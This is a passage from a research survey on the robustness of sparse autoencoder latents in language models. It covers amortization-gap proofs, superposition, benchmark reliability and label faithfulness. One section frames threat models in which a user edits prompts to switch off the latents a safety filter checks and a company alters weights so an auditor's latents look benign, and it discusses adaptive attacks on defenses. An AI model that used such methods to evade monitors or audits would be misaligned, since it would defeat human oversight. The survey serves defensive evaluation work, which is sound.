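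It's also unclear whether the latent is wrong in a way that matters. If the model's next layer reads the target direction with a dot product, it also gets 0.5, and the latent correctly shows what the model is about to use. The latent is misleading only if later layers cancel or ignore the false reading. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that a network can learn negative biases that remove small false readings, but an attacker can make the total interference large enough to overcome them.

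### What the amortization gap theorem proves

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) make the strongest theoretical case against the encoder, in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. They consider N features in M < N dimensions, with up to K ≥ 2 features active at once. They assume that the features are sparse enough, and their directions different enough, for a search to recover the true code. They prove that even then, no encoder made of one linear map followed by a nonlinearity can recover every such code, so some amortization gap always remains.

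The proof assumes a perfect encoder and derives a contradiction. Before the nonlinearity the encoder is linear, so its pre-activations for features 1 and 2 together are the sums of its pre-activations for each feature alone. Latent 1 must equal the exact strength of feature 1 whether or not feature 2 is present, so feature 2 must contribute exactly zero to latent 1. ReLU would remove a negative contribution when feature 2 is alone, but that contribution would lower latent 1 when both features are active. The same holds for every pair, so the N features must produce N independent pre-activations. But the encoder computes all its pre-activations from only M numbers, which can produce at most M independent ones.

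The encoder can miss a feature that is present, as an example with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, shows. Each pair has a dot product of −0.5. If feature 1 is active alone at strength 1, its activation has dot products of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 with the three features, and ReLU turns these into the correct code. If feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.3, the dot products are 0.85, −0.2 and −0.65, so ReLU sets the latent for feature 2 to zero even though the feature is present. A search would find feature 2, because if strengths can't be negative, only one code with at most two active features fits this activation.

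The theorem has limits that matter for manipulation. It requires exact strengths, so an encoder fails if it identifies every active feature but computes one strength 1% too low. It also covers all sparse codes, including rare and difficult ones, which O'Neill and colleagues say is why it doesn't conflict with earlier proofs that one-pass encoders can succeed with high probability on randomly drawn codes. An attacker may want exactly those rare, difficult codes, but someone who edits a prompt can't set feature strengths freely, and the theorem doesn't cover which codes a prompt can produce.

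More importantly, the theorem concerns accuracy, not stability. An encoder that halved every strength would have an amortization gap, yet small edits would move its latents less than before. A perfectly accurate method could still respond sharply to small changes, as the longer read-out vector in the example shows. So the theorem proves that encoders make mistakes a search could avoid, but not that these mistakes are why attacks succeed.

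O'Neill and colleagues estimated the gap on artificial data, mostly with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between its latents and the true feature strengths. In the cleanest comparison, every method used the true dictionary, so only the encoding differed. An encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard SAE encoder, and optimizing the code, starting from the SAE's, scored highest. In a related test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, encoders with a hidden layer had a slightly larger advantage.

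The results on a real language model are less clear. O'Neill and colleagues trained three systems on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small: a standard SAE, one whose encoder has a hidden layer, and a sparse coding method that runs 100 optimization steps for each batch. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and another copy used the description to predict where the latent would be active. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer but only about 0.6 for the standard SAE and sparse coding. The researchers think they trained the sparse coding method poorly. Each system also learned its own dictionary, so the differences may come from the dictionaries rather than the encoders. Optimizing the codes didn't by itself make the latents easier to interpret.

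These experiments used ordinary and artificial data, not attacked inputs. They also used ReLU, and O'Neill and colleagues leave JumpReLU and TopK to future work. The proof probably carries over to both, since they also pass active values through unchanged, but the size of the gap could differ.

### When are optimized codes stable?

Sparse coding theory has a separate stability result. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora, 2020) studies codes that minimize the same objective as above. It relies on a quantity called the encoder gap, which is unrelated to the amortization gap or to an SAE's encoder.

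Once the search has found the best code z, each dictionary direction d_i has some overlap with what is left over, h − Dz. For an active direction, the size of this overlap equals λ. For an inactive one it is at most λ, and the direction would enter the code if the overlap tried to grow beyond λ. The encoder gap is the distance that remains for the closest inactive direction:

τ = λ − max |d_i · (h − Dz)|, over the inactive directions i

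(The general definition, τ_s, ignores the s directions closest to entering, so that a few more may join the code.) Suppose that an attacker shifts h by at most ν. If τ_s is greater than 2ν, the whole code moves by at most

ν / √(1 − η_s)

where η_s is close to 0 if any s directions are almost perpendicular and close to 1 if some are nearly redundant. A dictionary with strongly overlapping directions therefore gives a weaker guarantee.

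The guarantee covers shifts in the activation, so it doesn't limit how far one token can move h. A stable code can also be wrong. In the example with λ = 0.1, the false code leaves an overlap of about 0.06 with each of the hundred other directions, so the encoder gap is about 0.04. Any further shift shorter than 0.02 leaves the target as the only active latent.

The encoder gap can't exceed the penalty λ, so the theorem can't guarantee stability against shifts longer than λ/2. A larger λ therefore allows a stronger guarantee, but in the table it also gives the absent target a strength of 0.40 instead of 0.08. Sulam and colleagues describe a similar conflict in their setting, where a larger penalty makes the code more stable but less expressive, which can hurt the classifier that uses it.

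### Does interference cause adversarial vulnerability in practice?

Stevinson and colleagues derived the best possible attack for a small linear network that squeezes several classes into fewer dimensions. Let W_e be the matrix that maps inputs to the compressed representation, and let w_j and w_k be the directions from which the network reads the original class and the attacker's class. For a fixed length, the most effective change to the input is proportional to

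W_eᵀ (w_k − w_j)

Each input value therefore changes in proportion to its overlap with the direction the attacker wants to move in, even if it has nothing to do with either class. The hundred nudges follow the same pattern, except that the target direction replaces w_k − w_j.

In these networks, a standard search found attacks that closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the representation had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. In image classifiers, the match depended on how tightly the network packed the classes. With ten classes in two dimensions, interference between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on other classes well (a correlation of 0.89), but with ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but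 don't claim it's necessary.

Their main experiments concern classes in a network's last layer, where the directions are known. Latents in the middle of a language model are harder to study because nobody knows the true features or how they overlap, so researchers have looked for indirect evidence. If interference makes models vulnerable, then adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs, should reduce superposition and make the model's activations easier for an SAE to reconstruct.

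Gorton and Lewis compared a standard ResNet18, an image classifier, with three versions that others had trained to withstand attacks of increasing size. They trained TopK SAEs with 8, 16 or 32 active latents on each model. At every sparsity level, the SAEs had lower reconstruction error on the more robust models. Gorton and Lewis had already measured superposition directly in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and found that adversarial training reduced it.

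Reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition in a real model. Gorton and Lewis write that they can't think of a change other than reduced superposition that would lower it, but adversarial training could also do so by concentrating the variation in activations into fewer dimensions. That would make the activations easier to compress, whether or not the remaining features overlap less.

A September 2026 test on GPT-2 Small suggests that something like this happens. For *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi trained a standard and a robust version from the same starting point on the same billion tokens, training the robust one against attacks that perturbed the token embeddings. As robustness increased, the variance of the activations fell off faster from the largest dimensions to the smallest.

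The effect on the SAEs was also small. The attack's damage to the model's predictions fell by 78%, but reconstruction error fell by only 2.65% (from 1.160 to 1.129). All three SAEs trained on the robust model had lower error than all three trained on the standard one. On normalized activations, error fell by about 12%. Both reductions are far smaller than the gain in robustness, so if superposition is the main cause of the vulnerability, reconstruction error is a poor proxy for superposition.

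Gorton and Lewis also counted active latents on attacked images. A strong multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351 in the last stage of ResNet18, and by 10 to 40% in earlier stages. A weaker one-step attack had almost no effect on the count in the last stage. Interference would produce extra active latents, but so might any activation unlike the SAE's training data.

Neither study compared how easily an attacker could switch latents in the standard and robust models. That comparison would be a more direct test, because if interference in the model causes the fragility, the latents of the robust models should be harder to manipulate.

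### How much can interference explain when nobody is attacking?

Latents also disappear in ordinary text, when there is no attacker. *Beyond a Bag of Features*, released in August 2026, compares prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding one to five adjectives typically removed 20 to 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The first adjective usually removed the most. The pattern appeared across several model families, including Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

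Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak tested whether interference could explain this. They added a combination of randomly chosen decoder directions to the activation for the plain noun and counted how many of the original latents disappeared. In the Gemma models, positive combinations removed about as many latents as real adjectives did in some early and middle layers. But the losses from real adjectives often grew in later layers, and the simulated losses didn't follow that trend. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, positive and negative combinations both removed many latents, although real adjectives caused losses of similar size in all the models. The researchers conclude that interference may contribute but is unlikely to be the main cause.

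The simulation is rough, so this is weaker evidence against interference than it first appears. The added vector was as long as the original activation and could combine up to 2,000 random directions, whereas a real adjective presumably changes fewer, more closely related directions. A mismatch between the simulation and the real adjective could mean that interference isn't the cause, or that random directions imitate "yellow" poorly.

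Other results from the same study are evidence against blaming the encoder alone. When Bolik and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on artificial activations, built as exact sums of nearly perpendicular features, the latents active for two features together were mostly the union of those active for each alone. This held even with twice as many features as dimensions, so one-pass encoders can handle some superposition when activations really are sums of features. In the middle layers of a Gemma model, about 60% of the latents that disappeared had been active at an earlier layer. The model may have already used that information, in which case the later latents correctly reflect a changed representation.

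Apart from margins and interference, the dictionary could also cause fragility through feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one. For example, a latent for "yellow tools" might activate instead of the one for "shovel". However, SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed similar losses, so this doesn't seem to be the main explanation either.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

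One could test the encoder's role by taking it out. Keep the SAE's dictionary, discard its encoder, and use a search to find the best sparse code for each activation. The experiment would have three steps:

1. Take texts that Li and colleagues' method has already attacked, and compute optimized codes for the original and edited versions.
2. Measure how many latents switch in the optimized codes, and compare this with how many switched in the encoder's codes.
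3. Run the attack again from the beginning, this time against the optimized codes.

The third step is essential because the old edits exploit a particular encoder, so their failure against a different method might only mean that they don't transfer. The new attack is feasible even though an optimized code has no simple formula, because Li and colleagues' search can work with a rough gradient. The amount of computation is also manageable. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on a model with 9 billion parameters, 100 optimization steps at one token take roughly 90 billion multiplications, less than half the number required to run the model on a 25-token text.

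If the optimized codes withstand both the old edits and the new attack, the encoder was the main problem, and replacing it would help. If they withstand only the old edits, the encoder had weaknesses of its own, but a better one would mostly force attackers to find different tokens. If the old edits change the optimized codes about as much as they changed the encoder's, the encoder matters little, and the fragility comes from the activation or the dictionary.

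That last result wouldn't prove that interference is the cause, because the edit may have changed what the model represents. Researchers could narrow down the cause by recording the length of Δh and each latent's margin, and by running the same comparison on synonyms and random tokens. They could also repeat the experiment in a toy network whose true features are known. In the hundred-directions example, sparse coding makes the same mistake as the encoder at a penalty of λ = 0.1 but mostly avoids it at λ = 0.01, so the choice of penalty could change whether the encoder appears to be the cause.

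O'Neill and colleagues did part of this by comparing encoders on a fixed dictionary, but without attacks. Sulam and colleagues did something close to the third step. They built artificial data from 120 directions in 100 dimensions, trained no encoder, and attacked a linear classifier that used the optimized codes. No attack within their theorem's guaranteed radius changed a label, and the guarantee was somewhat pessimistic. But the attacks targeted the label, so latents could have switched unnoticed. The largest overlap between any two directions was also only 0.054, about half the overlap that produced a false reading in the hundred-directions example.

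## How should the robustness of a dictionary be measured?

Sulam and colleagues could prove a guarantee because they had fixed in advance what the attacker could change and by how much. Tests of SAEs make these choices in different ways, so one study can call a dictionary fragile and another can call it stable without disagreeing about any fact. A test has to specify what the attacker may change (tokens, embeddings, pixels or activations), by how much, with what knowledge, toward what goal, and what must stay the same. The answers are very different for a user who wants to get past a latent-based filter and for a company that faces an audit:

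| | User evading a filter | Company facing an audit |
|---|---|---|
| **May change** | The prompt | The model's weights |
| **Limit on the change** | None, if the answer is still useful | The model must perform about as well as before |
| **Knows** | Perhaps only the model's replies | The whole model, and the dictionary if it is public |
| **Goal** | Switch off the latents that the filter checks | Make certain latents look benign on the auditor's inputs |
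| **Must stay fixed** | The harmful answer that the user wants | The behavior that the company wants to hide |

Neither attacker is limited to small edits. A user can rewrite the whole prompt, so the one-token limit in Li and colleagues' attacks is unrealistic. The limit is meant as a diagnostic, because a large change in the latents is suspicious when almost nothing in the text has changed. However, their attacker has full access to the model and the SAE, which most users lack.

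*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can see a model's weights and internal states, those who see only its output probabilities, and those who see only its text. For an SAE, a test also has to specify whether the attacker knows the dictionary and which latents the monitor checks. An attacker who knows only the model could train a substitute dictionary, but it might not match the monitor's. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a finding that only about 30% of latents recur when researchers retrain the same SAE with a different random seed. Still, some of the one-token edits worked on a different model, so keeping the dictionary secret is probably not a dependable defense.

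### Tokens and embeddings

Suppose a prompt has 15 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 256,000. An attacker who may replace one token has about 15 × 256,000 = 3.84 million options. A data-center GPU could run all of them through a model with 2 billion parameters in roughly an hour, so researchers could test every such edit for a small sample of prompts and find the worst case. With two replacements there are nearly 7 trillion options, and researchers can feasibly search only some of them.

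An embedding attack bypasses the vocabulary. It adds a vector δ_i to the embedding of each token i. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) keeps each shift within a small ball:

‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε for every token i

If each embedding has 3,584 entries, a 15-token prompt gives the attacker 53,760 continuous values to adjust. The attacker can also follow the gradient in many small steps, recomputing it after each one.

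An attacker who can change a model's embedding vectors directly is much more powerful than one who can only swap input tokens. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) compared the two attacks as ways to dictate the output of a model with 70 million parameters. An attacker swapping tokens needed to control about eight input tokens for each output token, while one changing the embedding vectors needed only about 1/24 of one token's vector, or roughly 190 times less. Fort attributes the gap to how much information each attacker controls. After adjusting for that, the two methods were within a factor of two of each other.

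The shifted embeddings, however, may not correspond to any text. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) matched shifted embeddings to the nearest real tokens and recovered the original tokens, even though the shifts had substantially changed the model's representations. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) points out that if the nearest token is a different one, it can be far from the original and change the meaning. Attacks on embeddings are more realistic for systems that feed vectors from images or retrieved documents directly into the model. Fort gives both as examples, though an attacker who controls only the image would still have to find pixels that produce the right vector.

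Whether resistance to embedding attacks shows resistance to token attacks depends on ε. If no other token lies within ε of each embedding, the attack doesn't cover even a single token swap, which moves one embedding much further. A dictionary could withstand every shift within ε and still fail when "several" is replaced with "Mesozoic". Studies that use embedding attacks should therefore report ε as a fraction of the typical distance between token embeddings.

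### Why a failed search proves little

Token attacks also use gradients, but only to guess which tokens to try. They estimate the effect of a swap by assuming that it grows linearly with the distance between the two embeddings. Suppose that moving a distance t in some direction changes a latent's pre-activation by 2t − t². The slope at the starting point is 2, so for a token at distance 0.5 the estimate is +1, and the true change is +0.75. For a token at distance 3, the estimate is +6 but the true change is −3, so the search would rank the worse token higher. *GlitchMiner* (2024) makes the same point about distant tokens and limits its search to nearby ones.

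Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how good these estimates are while searching for prompts that activate SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B as strongly as possible. Among the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates at each step, a token's rank had little effect on how often it helped, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top ranks. When they instead sampled tokens from the model's predictions, many of the helpful ones had mediocre or poor estimates.

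The results also depend on chance and on the choice of attack. Runs of GCG from the same starting prompt reached activations that differed by a median of 20% of the latent's highest activation in a text dataset. Cardoso and colleagues' method, which combines gradients with a gradient-free search, reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of 486 latents.

When an attack fails, the dictionary may be robust or the search may be weak. With the settings that Li and colleagues recommend, each attack tests between 1,000 and 6,000 candidates, at most about 2% of the possible replacements at one position. The possibility of weak search also makes trends across layers uncertain. In Cardoso and colleagues' tests, GCG performed worse in later layers, which might partly explain why targeted one-token attacks reached lower overlaps there.

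### What has to stay the same?

The loosest requirement is that the model's top answer doesn't change. But suppose a model gives "art" a probability of 0.90 and "music" 0.10 before an edit, and 0.55 and 0.45 afterwards. The top answer is still "art", although the model has become much less certain. A common measure of such changes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the original probabilities p with the new ones q:

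KL = Σ p · ln(p / q)

The KL divergence here is about 0.29. It would be 0.002 if the probabilities had moved only to 0.88 and 0.12. A test could require the KL divergence to stay below the value that substituting a typical synonym produces.

Measuring how much a token affects the model's output is better than assuming that the model ignores it because it looks like nonsense. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) used KL divergence to study garbled prompts that a search had optimized to work like ordinary ones. Replacing a single token with a placeholder generally changed the model's output more in the garbled prompts than in the ordinary ones, even though many tokens in the garbled prompts looked irrelevant.

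Neither measure settles whether the text still means the same thing. Li and colleagues' assumption that small edits make small changes in meaning has a formal version. If d_x is the number of token edits and d_c is the difference in meaning, there are positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that

L₁ · d_x ≤ d_c ≤ L₂ · d_x

In the sentence "The drug is safe for children", replacing "children" with "kids" and inserting "not" before "safe" are both one-token edits, but the first barely affects the meaning and the second reverses it. The inequality can hold for both edits only if L₁ is tiny and L₂ is large, and then it hardly constrains anything.

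The right-hand inequality rules out almost nothing. Two different texts are always at least one edit apart, so if differences in meaning have any upper limit, setting L₂ to that limit makes the inequality true for every pair. The left-hand inequality is false for any exact paraphrase, because d_c is zero and d_x is not.

Human raters could show more directly whether a change in the latents is a mistake. For a suppression attack, they could read the edited text without seeing the latents and judge only whether the concept in the latent's label is still there, not whether the whole meaning survived.

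Long edits can also leave a request unchanged. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, took 1,000 prompts and either surrounded them with irrelevant context or formatting, or made small edits to words and punctuation. In all 27 SAEs, which covered eight language models, the added context and formatting had a larger effect than the small edits on the latents that responded in a consistent direction across variants. These latents therefore tracked the size of the edit better than the content of the request. That isn't necessarily an error, since the model may still represent an irrelevant sentence.

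### Counting changed latents

The concept overlap ratio and the Jaccard similarity give different numbers for the same change. If 100 latents are active before an edit, 100 are active after it, and 30 are active both times, the overlap ratio is 0.30 but the Jaccard similarity is 30/170, or 0.18. Someone who compared the 0.30 from one study with the 0.18 from another might conclude that the second dictionary was more fragile.

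Both measures also ignore how strongly the latents are active. Imagine a text with one latent at strength 10 and nine at strength 0.1, and three possible edits:

| Edit | Original latents still active | Jaccard similarity | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silences the strong latent | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Silences the nine weak latents | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Adds ten new latents at strength 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

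By the first two measures, losing the nine weak latents is far worse than losing the strong one. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two lists of strengths, barely changes when the nine weak latents are lost. It has the opposite weakness, because a few strong latents that are active on nearly every text can keep the similarity high even when a weaker latent that a monitor relies on is lost.

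The similarity score also depends on the type of dictionary. If an edit strongly activates 20 new latents, a JumpReLU dictionary can keep all 100 original latents active, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.83. A TopK dictionary with all 100 places filled has to drop 20 of them, for a similarity of 0.67. Huang and colleagues point out an exception in their SAEs, which apply ReLU after choosing the top k, so some of the chosen latents can have negative scores and be inactive. They therefore count latents that lose their place separately from those whose own score falls to zero or below.

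The number of active latents can also distort a comparison. When Huang and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128 in GPT-2, the share of rare latents that survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7% on average, while quadrupling the size of the dictionary changed it by no more than about 2 percentage points. Comparisons of two training methods should therefore use the same L0. Otherwise, the sparser dictionary may look more robust only because it has fewer active latents.

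When an attack targets a single latent, it helps to report how much the other latents changed. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this for rewrites that aim to remove one latent's concept from a text. For a latent that responds to forms of "to be", the rewrite removed 66% of its activation and changed the other active latents by 17% on average. For a latent that responds to introductory phrases, the figures were 9% and 26%, so the rewrite changed the other active latents more, on average, than its target.

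If the latents feed a monitor, the most relevant measure is the effect on its decision. For a monitor that adds up latents with fixed weights w_f, the change in its score is exactly

Σ w_f · Δa_f

where Δa_f is the change in latent f. Ten latents with weight 0.1 that each lose 0.1 lower the score by 0.1 in total, while one latent with weight 0.5 that loses 3 lowers it by 1.5. Mei and Ma used this formula to study two classifiers of harmful prompts. In Gemma 3 4B, the latents that responded consistently to an edit contributed about 11 times as much to the change in score as other latents with similar weights. Large weights alone are therefore a poor guide to which latents make a monitor vulnerable.

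### Controls

An attack's effect is hard to interpret without knowing what other changes of the same size do. For shifts in pixels, embeddings or activations, the natural control is random noise with the same norm. For text, inserting a random token shows how much of the effect comes from adding something odd, and substituting a synonym shows how much comes from wording.

These controls should get as many attempts as the attack. An adversarial token is the best of thousands of candidates, so it should be compared with the best of an equal number of random tokens. Comparing it with the average random token exaggerates what the gradient contributes. Li and colleagues' synonym test has this problem because it averages over 50 rewrites of each text instead of taking the most damaging one. They report that none of the selected latents switched in any rewrite, so the conclusion about individual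 latents is unaffected. But the gap in the overlap ratio would probably have been smaller if the test had used the most damaging rewrite.

Controls can change how impressive a number looks. In Mei and Ma's experiment, the latents selected for consistency moved in the expected direction on 95% of new variants, compared with 76% for latents chosen at random from the same pool of strong responders.

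### Attacks designed for the defense

A new dictionary or detector may resist old attacks only because nobody designed those attacks for it. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses against attacks on language models. For most of them, the reported attack success rate was originally near zero, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise warns that tests without adaptive attacks can overestimate security.

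Those defenses protect a model's behavior, and latents may be harder or easier to attack, but the same standard makes sense. To test a supposedly robust dictionary, researchers should run the search again from the beginning with the new encoder in place, which SAEgis did not do for its detector. They should also include a search that doesn't use gradients, since a defense can make gradients less informative without removing the inputs that defeat it. Nasr and colleagues also argue against tight limits on computing power, because a defense that fails after a day on a cluster of GPUs isn't secure in any strong sense.

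### Does the standard benchmark test for this?

The most widely used set of tests for SAEs has no adversarial test. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, evaluate more than 200 SAEs with eight metrics:

- Loss recovered measures how well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation.
- Automated interpretability measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where it is active.
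- Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can identify a known concept.
- Feature absorption measures how often specific latents replace general ones.
- RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as a city's country, and leave related facts alone.
- Unlearning tests whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge without harming other abilities.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether deleting a few latents can remove a bias from a classifier.
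- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier.

The last four evaluations change the latents and measure the consequences, whereas an adversarial test would change the input and measure the latents. Version 0.6.0 of the software, described in SAE Bench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adds a second form of sparse probing but still no adversarial test. Such a test would be awkward to include because Karvonen and colleagues want each evaluation to give reproducible results within one to two hours per SAE, and a good attack is slow and partly random.

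Some of the existing metrics are unreliable even without an attacker. Chanin audited six of the evaluations, including the newer form of sparse probing, but not absorption or unlearning. He first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The newer sparse probing score varied by 0.2% of its average, while the TPP score with 50 latents deleted varied by 23%. At that setting, the average TPP score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably separate them.

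Chanin also scored SAEs repeatedly during training. With 500 latents deleted, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as though training made the SAEs worse. He then used artificial activations with known features, so he could include a perfect SAE. At the standard setting of SCR, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP. The newer form of sparse probing was the most reliable metric, but even it could not easily separate variants of the same design.

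A robustness score would need to pass the same checks. Suppose an attack's success rate had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points over five repeated searches. By Chanin's formula, the success rates on two dictionaries would have to differ by about 8 points for the difference to be detectable from one search on each.

The artificial data came from *SynthSAEBench*, which could also help with the hardest part of an adversarial test, deciding whether a latent is wrong. Its 16,384 features are known exactly, so a researcher could shift an activation and check which latents no longer match the features present. But the activations don't come from a language model, so there is no text to edit, and the test would cover only attackers who can change activations directly.

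## Do natural-language labels of latents survive a search for counterexamples?

Many natural-language labels of latents don't survive a search for counterexamples. Several groups have searched for texts that contradict labels, and they often succeed with fluent, ordinary sentences. Outside artificial data, researchers can usually compare a latent only with its label, so a wrong label may make the latent seem to misfire when it is behaving as usual.

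### Writing a label

Dictionaries are too large to label by hand, so language models write the labels. *DECODE* (2026) gives a typical size of 16,384 to 262,144 latents and warns that language models are prone to writing unfaithful labels.

Delisle and Tan generate and score descriptions with a fairly standard procedure. For each latent, they show a language model up to ten of the texts that activate it most, plus five from each quartile of its nonzero activations, and ask for a one-sentence description. Each text contains the token at which the latent was active and up to 32 tokens before it. They score the description by how well a second model can use it to predict which new texts activate the latent.

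The difficulty of this test depends on the inactive texts. A label as vague as "programming" can do well against random ones, because most random texts have nothing to do with programming. Delisle and Tan therefore add inactive texts that activate another latent with a similar decoder direction. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) also found that closely related inactive sentences better expose labels that are too broad.

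High scores on automated label tests are weak evidence that a dictionary has found real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions in which some components stayed random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the trained ones 0.90.

### Precision and recall

A label can fail because texts that fit it don't activate the latent, or because texts that don't fit it do. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measure both by treating the label as a prediction of when the unit will be active:

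precision = texts that fit the label and activate the unit / all texts that fit the label

recall = texts that fit the label and activate the unit / all texts that activate the unit

Suppose a latent has the label "days of the week", and a researcher tests it on 200 sentences. The latent is active on 30 of the 50 sentences that mention a day and on 10 of the 150 that don't. The label's precision is 30/50, or 0.60, and its recall is 30/40, or 0.75.

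If the researcher instead asks how well the latent detects days of the week, precision and recall swap values. The latent is right in 30 of the 40 cases where it is active, and it catches 30 of the 50 mentions. Studies use both conventions, so it's worth checking what an author means by a "false positive". For someone monitoring a model for a dangerous concept, low precision of the label is the more worrying failure, because the latent then misses texts that contain the concept.

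### Early tests on neurons

Researchers labeled single neurons from their top examples before they did the same with latents. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much these labels can depend on the choice of texts. In BERT, an older language model from Google, the questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

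Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets occupying different regions of the activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction are of different kinds in each dataset. For random directions, both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences about as often as they did for neurons (82% and 80% of the time). A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore not enough to show that a direction has one meaning.

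In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. In some experiments, GPT-4 also proposed counterexamples and revised the label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. They scored each label by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels from the best-scoring 0.6%. For each label, they had another model write sentences that fit it and searched a large corpus for text that activated the labeled neuron. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was also active on "Philadelphia".

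High scores were possible because each score used only ten texts, five with top activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If "2001" occurs in 0.1% of texts, there is about a 99.5% chance that none of the five random texts contains it, and the label can then get a perfect score. If the label were tested on texts written to fit it, and half of them contained "2001", its precision would be only 0.5.

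### Testing a label on the model

Newer methods run such tests while they write the label. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, use GPT-5 to carry out a series of small experiments on each latent:

1. Read ten strongly activating texts and write four hypotheses about what activates the latent.
2. For each hypothesis, write a text that should activate the latent if the hypothesis is right.
3. Run the text through the model and measure the latent.
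4. Accept the hypothesis, reject it, refine it, or keep it and try another text.
5. Once no hypothesis is still open, combine the accepted ones into a label.

The Neuronpedia label for one latent in Qwen3 4B covered English negative contractions with "n't". But "won't" and "don't" did not activate the latent, and SAGE narrowed the label to "can't".

To compare labels, Han and colleagues had a model write new texts from each label alone. They counted a text as a success if it activated the latent to more than half of its highest activation in the original ten examples. Averaged over the 12 layers they tested, the success rate was 30% for Neuronpedia's labels and 59% for SAGE's. In the worst layer, the success rate for SAGE's labels was only 23%. The sample was small, with ten latents per layer.

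A second measure, the correlation between measured activations and those a model predicted from the label, improved less, rising from 0.64 to 0.71 on average. Narrowing a label improves precision by making it easier to write texts that activate the latent, but the narrower label may leave out other texts that activate the latent.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, use measured activations to train a model that labels latents. They first fine-tune a language model to produce a latent's Neuronpedia label when they add the latent's decoder direction to the activation at one token of a fixed prompt. The model then proposes six labels for each of a set of other latents, and a second model writes four texts from each label. A label's score is the latent's highest activation on those four texts. They train the labeling model further to make the best-scoring label more likely and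 a lower-scoring one less likely, then repeat the process once with the improved model.

On 300 new latents in each of six layers, texts written from Neuronpedia's default labels strongly activated the latent 27% of the time on average. The average was 49% for SAEExplainer's labels and 43% for labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in the ordinary way. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using a stronger label writer, and training on activations adds a smaller gain.

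He and colleagues give two examples in which a text that fits the published label has no effect on the latent:

| | Latent 1943, Gemma 2 9B | Latent 31936, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Published label** | Coding syntax, web development or programming instructions | Third-person singular verbs ending in "-s" |
| **Text written from it** | Instructions for adding a button to an HTML template | A sentence about an analyst who "checks" figures and "signs" a report |
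| **Activation** | 0 | 0 |
| **SAEExplainer's label** | The programming language Dart and some of its libraries | Film titles that include the word "Hates" |
| **Activation on a text written from it** | 135.5 | 12.4 |
| **Highest activation in Neuronpedia's records** | 80.6 | 3.0 |

Both published labels are clearly too broad, because for each one, an ordinary sentence that fits the label leaves the latent at zero. It's less certain that the new labels are complete. The score rewards a label for the strongest activation it leads to and doesn't penalize it for omitting weaker but more common uses. The text for the second latent uses "Hates" three times and activates the latent four times as strongly as anything in Neuronpedia's records, so it may be an extreme case. He et al. noticed a related trade-off when they let the model choose among more candidate labels. The labels became better at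 producing activating texts but worse at describing how the latent affects the model's output.

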